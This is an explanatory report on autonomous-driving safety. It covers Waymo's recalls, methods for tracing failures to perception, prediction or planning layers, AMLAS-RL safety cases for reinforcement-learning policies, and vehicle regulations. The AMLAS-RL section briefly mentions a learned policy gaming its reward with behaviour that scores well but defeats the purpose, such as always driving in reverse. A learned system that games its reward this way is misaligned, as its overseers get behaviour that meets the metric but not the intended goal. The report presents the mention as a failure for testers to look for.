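On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006, which covers 2,895 Waymo vehicles, to examine whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. The query is not a finding that the fix failed. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the regulator had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix. The total number of incidents is confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Waymo said it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

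The regulator's statement and Waymo's can both be true, because the later incidents may have happened between November and March. The fix could also have reduced the rate of incidents even if most of them came after it. If there were 10 incidents in the two months before the fix and 15 in the next twelve, 60 per cent would have come after it, but the monthly rate would have fallen by three quarters. Even so, 15 incidents would be too many for a fault the company had described as repaired.

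Waymo's reply is also limited evidence. Schools close for the summer, and a citation depends on a person or camera catching the car. The first known case, on 22 September, led to no citation, and Waymo found it through its own monitoring. A failure rate would be more informative, but calculating one requires knowing how many times the cars met a stopped school bus. In December 2025, NHTSA requested that number for every vehicle (*Information Request ID PE25013-1*).

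### Construction zones and an uncertain cause

In July 2026 Waymo filed another recall, for 3,871 vehicles, because its cars had driven into closed construction zones on freeways. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 such entries. Six were in Phoenix in April, where the cars did not recognise ramp closure signs. The other seven were in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May, where the cars drove between the cones that closed a lane. Waymo says these seven happened because the cars wrongly put avoiding other hazards first "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone.

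A failure can have two causes that nobody can rank, because correcting either one would have prevented it. Suppose the next lane is closed, but a car's perception layer gives the closure a probability of only 30 per cent. The penalty for entering a closed lane is 100 points, and the penalty for staying behind a hazard in the present lane is 50. The expected penalty for changing lanes is therefore 30 points, so the car enters the closed lane. If the perception layer had been certain of the closure, the expected penalty would have been 100 points and the car would have stayed out. It would also have stayed out if the designers had set the penalty for entering a closed lane at 200, because the expected penalty would then have been 60.

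Other faults are easier to trace to one layer. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) concerns Waymo cars that may slow down but not stop after detecting a flooded lane on a higher-speed road. Because the car has already detected the water, the error is in its choice of action.

To address the construction-zone problem, Waymo improved recognition, changed the priorities and made cars slow down when they might be in such a zone. Making all three changes at once was reasonable because workers' lives were at risk, but it makes any later failure harder to trace. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars entered an active closure on a freeway south of San Francisco. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the driverless cars from freeways six days later, noting that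 the new incidents came despite the corrections made after May. Kelety's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026) reports that Waymo then suspended freeway rides in every city where it offered them. The company said the construction-zone entries had caused no injuries or collisions. Neither news report identifies the layer that failed.

Neither the school-bus filing nor the construction-zone filing mentions reinforcement learning. Waymo says elsewhere that it uses reinforcement learning to train its driving system, but this isn't evidence that the training caused either failure. Hand-written priorities could have produced the same behaviour.

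### Finding the layer at fault

Small errors in an early layer often become visible only in a later one, as *A Systematic Mapping Study on the Debugging of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) explains. The layer where engineers first notice a problem may therefore be working correctly on bad input.

Several layers can also have errors in the same run. In *MoDitector*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) used two existing test programs to make Pylot, an open-source driving system, crash in CARLA. They could not assign 237 of the 363 collisions to a single layer, usually because more than one layer had errors. They also added random errors to one layer at a time in 100 runs that had gone well. Errors of up to 0.1 m in the predicted paths led to a failure in about 1 per cent of runs, compared with 45 per cent for errors of up to 1 m. An error logged just before a crash may therefore not be its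 cause.

Engineers can learn more by replaying the incident with one layer's output corrected than by reading the log alone. *Towards Automated Driving Violation Cause Analysis in Scenario-Based Testing* (Wan, Huai and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with the fatal collision between an Uber test car and a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. The car detected her 5.2 seconds before the impact but classified her as a stationary vehicle, and later as an unknown static object. Each change of class erased the record of her movement, so the car predicted her path wrongly. The log shows that the prediction was wrong, but not whether the predictor would have been right if the perception layer had classified her correctly.

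Their method works as follows:

1. Run the failure in a simulator, which knows the true state of everything in the scene.
2. Replace the outputs of perception, prediction, localisation and control with ideal ones. If the car still fails, the planner is at fault.
3. If the car no longer fails, restore the real outputs and correct one layer at a time, to find the layer whose correction prevents the failure.
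4. Search for the last moment at which correcting that layer would still have prevented it.

The method identified the right layer for every real bug in a set from open-source driving software. In tests that included planted faults, it narrowed the search to the single correct output in more than 98 per cent of cases.

Engineers could replay each Bay Area entry in a similar way, once with the closed lane marked correctly in the perception layer's output and once with that output unchanged but the priorities corrected.

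| Closure marked correctly | Priorities corrected | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Car stays out | Car enters | The car failed to recognise the zone |
| Car enters | Car stays out | The priorities were wrong |
| Car stays out | Car stays out | Either repair would have been enough |
| Car enters | Car enters | Both need repair, or the cause lies elsewhere |

The same approach would work for the school buses. Engineers could give the car a correct prediction that the bus will stay where it is and see whether the car stays too. For the January violation, they could change the remote agent's answer to "Yes".

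A replay is informative only if the simulator first reproduces the failure. Engineers also can't substitute an ideal planner, because no known planner always finds the best plan in time, so they may blame a planner for a crash that was unavoidable. Waymo's design is harder to test this way because its decoder uses learned vectors as well as the list of objects. If engineers correct the list, the vectors may still contain the error, and nobody can write a correct vector by hand. They would have to alter the sensor data instead, for example by making the cones easier to see, and let the encoder compute new vectors.

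If a scene is too hard to rebuild, engineers can work from the recording. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026) describes a way to do this for heavy vehicles. Without a replay, however, engineers can't check whether a correction would have changed the outcome. Even when they know which layer failed, finding the exact fault in its code remains difficult, according to *Hierarchical Fault Localization for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026).

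An outside investigator needs the layers' outputs as well as the video. In its December 2025 letter, NHTSA asked Waymo for video of each school-bus incident, together with the planned paths and the predicted paths of other road users. Where these did not explain the car's behaviour, it also wanted views of the perception layer. The letter requested a dated list of relevant design changes since March 2020 as well. This material would let an investigator see what the car predicted when it moved off and which software version produced the prediction.

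### Retesting after a change

Companies often install new software on a few cars first, but this would probably not have caught the school-bus fault. The 12 citations fell within about seven weeks, or 1.7 a week for the whole fleet. If 5 per cent of the cars had run the new release for four weeks, the expected number of citations would have been 0.3, with a 71 per cent chance of none. Engineers therefore need to look for such faults before the release:

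1. **Isolate the change.** Keep every other layer fixed and record all the versions. If several changes have to go out together, test each one alone and then test the combination.
2. **Compare the old and new layers on the same recordings.** List the cases in which their outputs differ, starting with those that change the car's action. With a new predictor, this could pick out stopped buses that it wrongly expects to move.
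3. **Check everything that uses the changed output.** For each later rule or feature, test situations in which it conflicts with another rule, such as clearing the way for a bus and staying still for it.
4. **Run the complete old and new systems in closed loop.** Use the same scenarios for both, including past incidents and variations on them, such as a bus approached from a side street or a wrong answer from remote assistance. If only the new system fails, replay the run with the changed layer's output corrected.
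5. **Measure the layer's errors again.** Update the error models used in training, the bounds used in proofs and the settings of the safety filter. If the policy needs retraining, repeat the comparison with the new policy, because its driving may change the errors.
6. **Release the software gradually.** Count encounters as well as failures, decide in advance what result will stop the release, and keep the old version ready.
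7. **Test the repair of any fault in the same way.** Count encounters without a failure until the rule of three gives a low enough bound. A later change to any layer restarts that count, unless they can show that it doesn't affect how the car behaves around school buses.

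## Assembling the safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers use it to give the reasons for deciding whether a particular version of the system may carry passengers, because test results, proofs and crash counts do not settle that question by themselves. The case contains claims, such as "the car stops before an occupied crossing", and arguments for why several smaller claims would together make a larger one true. Evidence supports the smallest claims. The case should also state its assumptions, which are facts the argument needs but does not establish.

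*What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?* (Bragg and Habli, 2018) gives an early outline of a safety case for a learned policy. It uses Goal Structuring Notation, a common type of diagram in which boxes of different shapes hold the claims, their context and the strategies that link them. A diamond marks a claim that still needs support. The top claim is that the system is "acceptably safe", and the context has to define what is acceptable, what belongs to the system and where it operates.

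Four smaller claims support the top one: that the system is in a safe configuration, that it can change its behaviour without creating new hazards, that it can move safely into a fail-safe state, and that it is safe in that state. Bragg and Habli were thinking of a policy that keeps learning in service. If engineers fix the policy before release, the second claim applies to each software update instead. The outline contains no evidence for any of the four claims.

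### Six stages for a learned policy

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems) is a method for building a safety case around a network trained on labelled examples. Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025), in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, adapted it for learned policies. Their version, AMLAS-RL, has six stages:

1. **Scoping.** Describe the system and its operating conditions, and decide which safety requirements the policy has to meet.
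2. **Requirements.** Translate these into requirements that engineers can train and test for.
3. **Data.** Write a training plan, a test plan for the developers and a verification plan for a separate team.
4. **Learning.** Choose the reward, train the policy and run the developers' tests.
5. **Verification.** The separate team carries out its own plan, which the developers have not seen.
6. **Deployment.** Put the policy into the complete system, test it in realistic missions and log its errors.

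Each stage adds a part of the written argument. If the policy fails a requirement, the engineers return to an earlier stage.

The third stage differs most from the original method. A detector learns from a fixed set of images, which engineers can check for relevance, accuracy, balance and completeness. A policy produces its own data by acting, so AMLAS-RL applies the same checks to the simulator and the training plan. The simulator must have sensors that match the real ones, correct physics and a world that covers the operating conditions, and training must revisit situations often enough.

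Imrie and colleagues work through the stages with a simulated two-wheeled delivery vehicle. It has to reach a goal in an area with eight unsafe zones and one obstacle, all in random positions. Its policy receives 48 range readings and sets the speeds of the two wheels. The requirements are:

- The vehicle reaches the goal before its energy runs out on at least 60 per cent of missions.
- It spends no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones.
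- It hits the obstacle on at most 10 per cent of missions.

The limit of 20 steps came from a hazard analysis, which is also the first step of RL-STPA. The vehicle has enough energy for 250 steps, so a test run ends there, but a training run can last 500 steps to let the policy explore more. The second and third requirements became reward penalties of 0.1 for each step in an unsafe zone and 10 for a collision. Because these penalties are fixed, training does not enforce the limits themselves, and only the tests can show whether the policy keeps to them.

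### Why the policy's requirements overlap with the system's

Engineers can give a detector its own requirement, such as the maximum share of pedestrians it may miss, and judge each of its outputs right or wrong. A single policy action is harder to judge because its safety can depend on the actions that follow. If a car travelling at 10 m/s is 20 m from an occupied crossing, "go" is safe if the policy chooses "stop" within the next second, and dangerous otherwise.

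Imrie and colleagues therefore judge whole sequences of actions, which means judging what the vehicle does. Their policy controls all of the vehicle's movements, so the three requirements from the first stage apply unchanged in the second. The overlap would be smaller if the policy only steered and another program controlled the speed.

This overlap is awkward when one company makes the driving software and another makes the vehicle, as Wayve and Nissan plan to do. A British paper of October 2026, in a collection of regulatory documents by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), considers approving driving systems separately from vehicles. That would avoid assessing the same software again for every vehicle model. But the paper warns that the requirements are hard to split, that suppliers may withhold information and that legal responsibility could become unclear.

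### What verification found

The developers ran 1,000 tests with random positions. The verification team ran 500 more, then 250 in which the vehicle started 0.2 to 0.3 m from the obstacle. The team also built a probabilistic model from 5,000 runs and calculated its results with a model checker.

| Measure | Limit | Developers' tests | Random starts | Starts near the obstacle | Model checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
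| Reached the goal in time | At least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| Average steps in unsafe zones | 20 | 15.9 | 15.5 | 23.5 | 17.5 |
| Hit the obstacle | At most 10% | 7.6% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

The policy met all three limits on average but violated the first two when it started near the obstacle. The developers' random tests had not revealed these violations.

The evidence is too weak to show whether the first requirement is met. A result of 60.2 per cent in 1,000 runs is compatible with a true rate from 57 to 63 per cent, and 57.6 per cent in 250 runs is compatible with a true rate above 60 per cent. If the observed rate stayed at 60.4 per cent, the team would need about 40,000 runs to show with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is above 60 per cent.

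The second requirement limits every mission, but the test results are only averages. If the vehicle spent 62 steps in unsafe zones on a quarter of its missions and none on the rest, the average would be 15.5 and the policy would seem to pass. The failure near the obstacle is more certain, because an average of 23.5 means that at least one mission exceeded 20.

The paper also contains two errors. In the formulas for the model checker, the labels for reaching the goal and hitting the obstacle are swapped, so the printed version requires a collision on at least 60 per cent of missions. The printed reward subtracts a negative penalty, which would reward the vehicle for collisions. The results fit the intended versions, so the errors are probably only in the write-up. But a model checker gives no warning if engineers enter the wrong formula, so someone has to compare the formulas with the original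 requirements.

Imrie and colleagues advise going back to the third stage but do not report a second attempt, so the sixth stage is only a plan. In that stage, they would test complete deliveries, record the actions that lead to each fault and possibly add a safety filter. They would also look for behaviour that earns reward but defeats the purpose, such as always driving in reverse, which could endanger the load.

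Imrie and colleagues also leave open how to separate the third and fourth stages. Engineers choose the reward in the fourth stage, but it affects which situations the policy explores, and so changes the data that the third stage is supposed to control. The example has no learned perception layer, and it assumes that the simulator captures the vehicle and its surroundings perfectly. They plan to repeat the work with a physical robot, where that assumption will no longer hold.

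### A safety argument for the crossing

A short safety case for the car at the crossing could begin with the claim that, on dry city streets in daylight and at up to 10 m/s, the car enters an occupied crossing on at most one approach in 100,000. The number is hypothetical. In a real case, someone would have to decide what risk is acceptable, since testing can't determine that.

Three assumptions each support more than one piece of evidence:

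- A: The detector does not miss the same person throughout an approach.
- B: The brakes can slow the car by at least 5 m/s².
- C: The car still drives as it did when engineers collected the data.

| Claim | Evidence | Separate assumption | Shared assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The detector reports a pedestrian while the car can still stop | Component tests, scored by whole approach | The people in the tests resemble those on the road | C |
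| After a report, the car stops in time | Proof | The distance estimate is wrong by at most 0.5 m | B, C |
| The complete system stops in time | Closed-loop simulation | Simulated pedestrians move like real ones | A, B |
| The safety filter stops the car if the policy does not | Tests with deliberately unsafe proposals | The filter responds quickly enough | A, B |
| Cars in service rarely enter an occupied crossing | Operating record | Future streets resemble past ones | A, C |

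Assumption A matters most here. In the earlier example of 10,000 approaches, the car without a filter failed to stop in 3 per cent, and the filter, which used the same detector, missed the person in 2 per cent. If the engineers treated these failures as independent, they would multiply the two figures and expect 6 failures, but the real number is 200.

The operating record would not correct this mistake if it came from the car's own logs, because they would list the 200 crossings as empty. A simulation that didn't model persistent misses would not contain these failures either. The simulation, the filter tests and the operating record would then agree but be wrong for the same reason. Only the component tests could reveal the problem, and only if they included enough people who are hard to see.

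Engineers can reduce this dependence by adding evidence that does not need assumption A. A second filter could check the lidar data for any solid object, and police reports or complaints could reveal pedestrians missing from the car's logs. For assumption B, engineers can measure braking with worn tyres and base the proof on the weakest braking they record. Assumption C may fail whenever the policy changes, so they have to measure the detector's errors again after each update.

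The operating record alone could not support the top claim for a very long time. By the rule of three, the cars would first need to make 300,000 approaches to occupied crossings without a failure, all with equivalent software.

The top claim also assumes that the car can detect when the road is wet or the light is poor. The National Academies' committee points out that a system may need learned perception to determine whether it is within its operating conditions, and this perception makes errors too. If the same camera is used both to assess the light and to detect pedestrians, low sun could cause both to fail.

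### Rules and standards

Most current vehicle rules and standards can apply to a learned planner without naming its training method. The table covers three voluntary standards, two new sets of UN rules and a proposal from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA).

| Document | Date | Legal force | Is reinforcement learning covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | 2022 | Voluntary | Yes, but not specifically |
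| UL 4600 | Third edition, 2023 | Voluntary | Yes, but not specifically |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | December 2024 | Voluntary | Only through general principles |
| UN Regulation No. 185 | Vote in June 2026 | Not yet in force; will bind countries that apply it | Yes, but not specifically |
| UN Global Technical Regulation No. 26 | Vote in June 2026 | Takes effect through national rules | Yes, but not specifically |
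| EASA proposal NPA 2025-07 | November 2025 | None yet | No, planned for later |

ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise even though nothing has broken, for example when a detector works as designed but misses a pedestrian. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), lists safety properties of AI systems that developers can use in their arguments. It covers the principles of well-understood kinds of machine learning but not the details of any method, so it offers little specific help with a learned policy. ISO marked it for revision in February 2026. UL 4600 covers the safety case itself and requires evidence and reasoning for every safety claim about an autonomous product.

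The UN rules also rely more on the safety case, safety management and monitoring in service than on fixed pass-or-fail tests, according to *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) by UNECE, the UN commission responsible for the rules. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reports that manufacturers must test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and show that their simulators are credible. The system must drive at least as well as a competent human, which is a higher standard than the average driver in Waymo's comparison but harder to measure.

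A United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July gives countries six months to object to Regulation No. 185. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will take effect at the end of that period, later than the month or so that UN News expected. Once it does, vehicles from one participating country can go on sale in the others without further checks, as The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports. The United States, China and Canada voted for the parallel Global Technical Regulation, which has the same requirements but no mutual recognition.

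An expert quoted in University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026) calls the rules technology neutral, which means they also apply to policies trained by reinforcement learning. It is less clear how regulators will assess such policies. In October 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan proposed examining whether end-to-end systems need their own requirements, because investigators may be unable to reproduce a failure or find its cause. Britain pointed out that some requirements in Regulation No. 185 have no matching assessment. A guidance document that might settle some of these questions could be adopted in March 2027, according to UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

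EASA's proposal covers AI that assists people or works in a team with them. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the proposal applies to supervised and unsupervised learning, and that EASA will extend it to reinforcement learning and hybrid systems later. Until then, a drone with a supervised detector and a policy trained by reinforcement learning would have guidance only for the detector. EASA intends the final text to provide "acceptable means of compliance", which are recognised ways of meeting the law but not the only ones.

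### The gap between machine learning and safety engineering

A safety case needs evidence that machine learning cannot yet fully supply. The National Academies' committee found in 2025 that learned components do not yet meet the standards for safety-critical systems, because their statistical methods give too little weight to rare events. Training usually minimises average error, so a network can score well and still fail in rare situations. The committee therefore recommends dividing the operating conditions into scenarios and setting stricter error limits where mistakes would do more harm.

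Another part of the gap is that a learned component has a set of training examples instead of a written specification, and those examples can never include every possible input. Engineers also have to assume that the unfamiliar objects in their tests are representative of those the system will encounter later. The committee found that they cannot check this assumption before deployment.

Evaluation is even less developed for complete systems than for their parts. Machine learning researchers mostly measure the accuracy of single models, while methods for judging a whole system in its real setting are "largely a green field", according to a National Academies committee. It also judged that methods for proving properties of networks were orders of magnitude behind the perception models then in use, and called for a new engineering discipline that combines machine learning with systems engineering.

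The committee's demand for verified accuracy throughout the operating conditions may be impossible to meet in full. The committee also expects systems on open roads to keep encountering new kinds of objects within those conditions, and nobody can verify accuracy on objects they haven't thought of. A safety case can make the more modest claim that the car slows down for things it does not recognise, and that the company then collects data on them and retrains the system. Even this depends on the car detecting that something is new, which the committee says no detector does perfectly.

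### Confirmation bias and its remedies

The people who write a safety case want to show that a system is safe, so they may look for supporting evidence and explain away the rest. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, made this criticism in 2011 and argued that analysts should look for ways a system could be dangerous. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because those involved assumed that an aircraft that had flown successfully for decades was safe anyway. A company whose vehicles have driven millions of miles safely could make the same mistake.

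Independent reviewers can correct some of this bias. In the AMLAS-RL example, the policy met every requirement in the developers' tests, but the verification team's plan exposed its weakness near the obstacle. The National Academies' committee wants verification teams to collect their own data, and suggests that several teams write the requirements separately because disagreements between them can reveal gaps. But nominal independence is not enough. The Nimrod case also had an independent adviser, and both teams in the AMLAS-RL example used the same simulator, so neither could have found an error in it.

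Measurements from operation are a second remedy. Bragg and Habli distinguish lagging indicators, such as crashes, from leading indicators, which give warning before anyone is hurt. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the European Commission tested two leading indicators on driving records with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with an AUROC of 0.883, and time to collision scored 0.832.

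These are good scores, but crashes are rare. An indicator with an AUROC of 0.883 might flag 80 per cent of crashes and 20 per cent of normal drives. If one drive in 10,000 ended in a crash, it would flag about 2,000 normal drives for every crash that occurred. Such an indicator is therefore more useful for following trends across a fleet than for judging a single drive.

Indicators guard best against confirmation bias when the company decides in advance what result would disprove a claim. Suppose the company predicts in its safety case that the filter will override the policy at 1 per cent of occupied crossings, and the rate in the first month is 3 per cent. The company then has to revise the case, even if nobody has been hurt.

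This check has the same weakness as the operating record in the crossing example, because the car cannot log a near miss with a pedestrian its detector failed to detect. Some indicators therefore have to come from outside the car, such as the school districts' counts of illegal passes by Waymo's cars.
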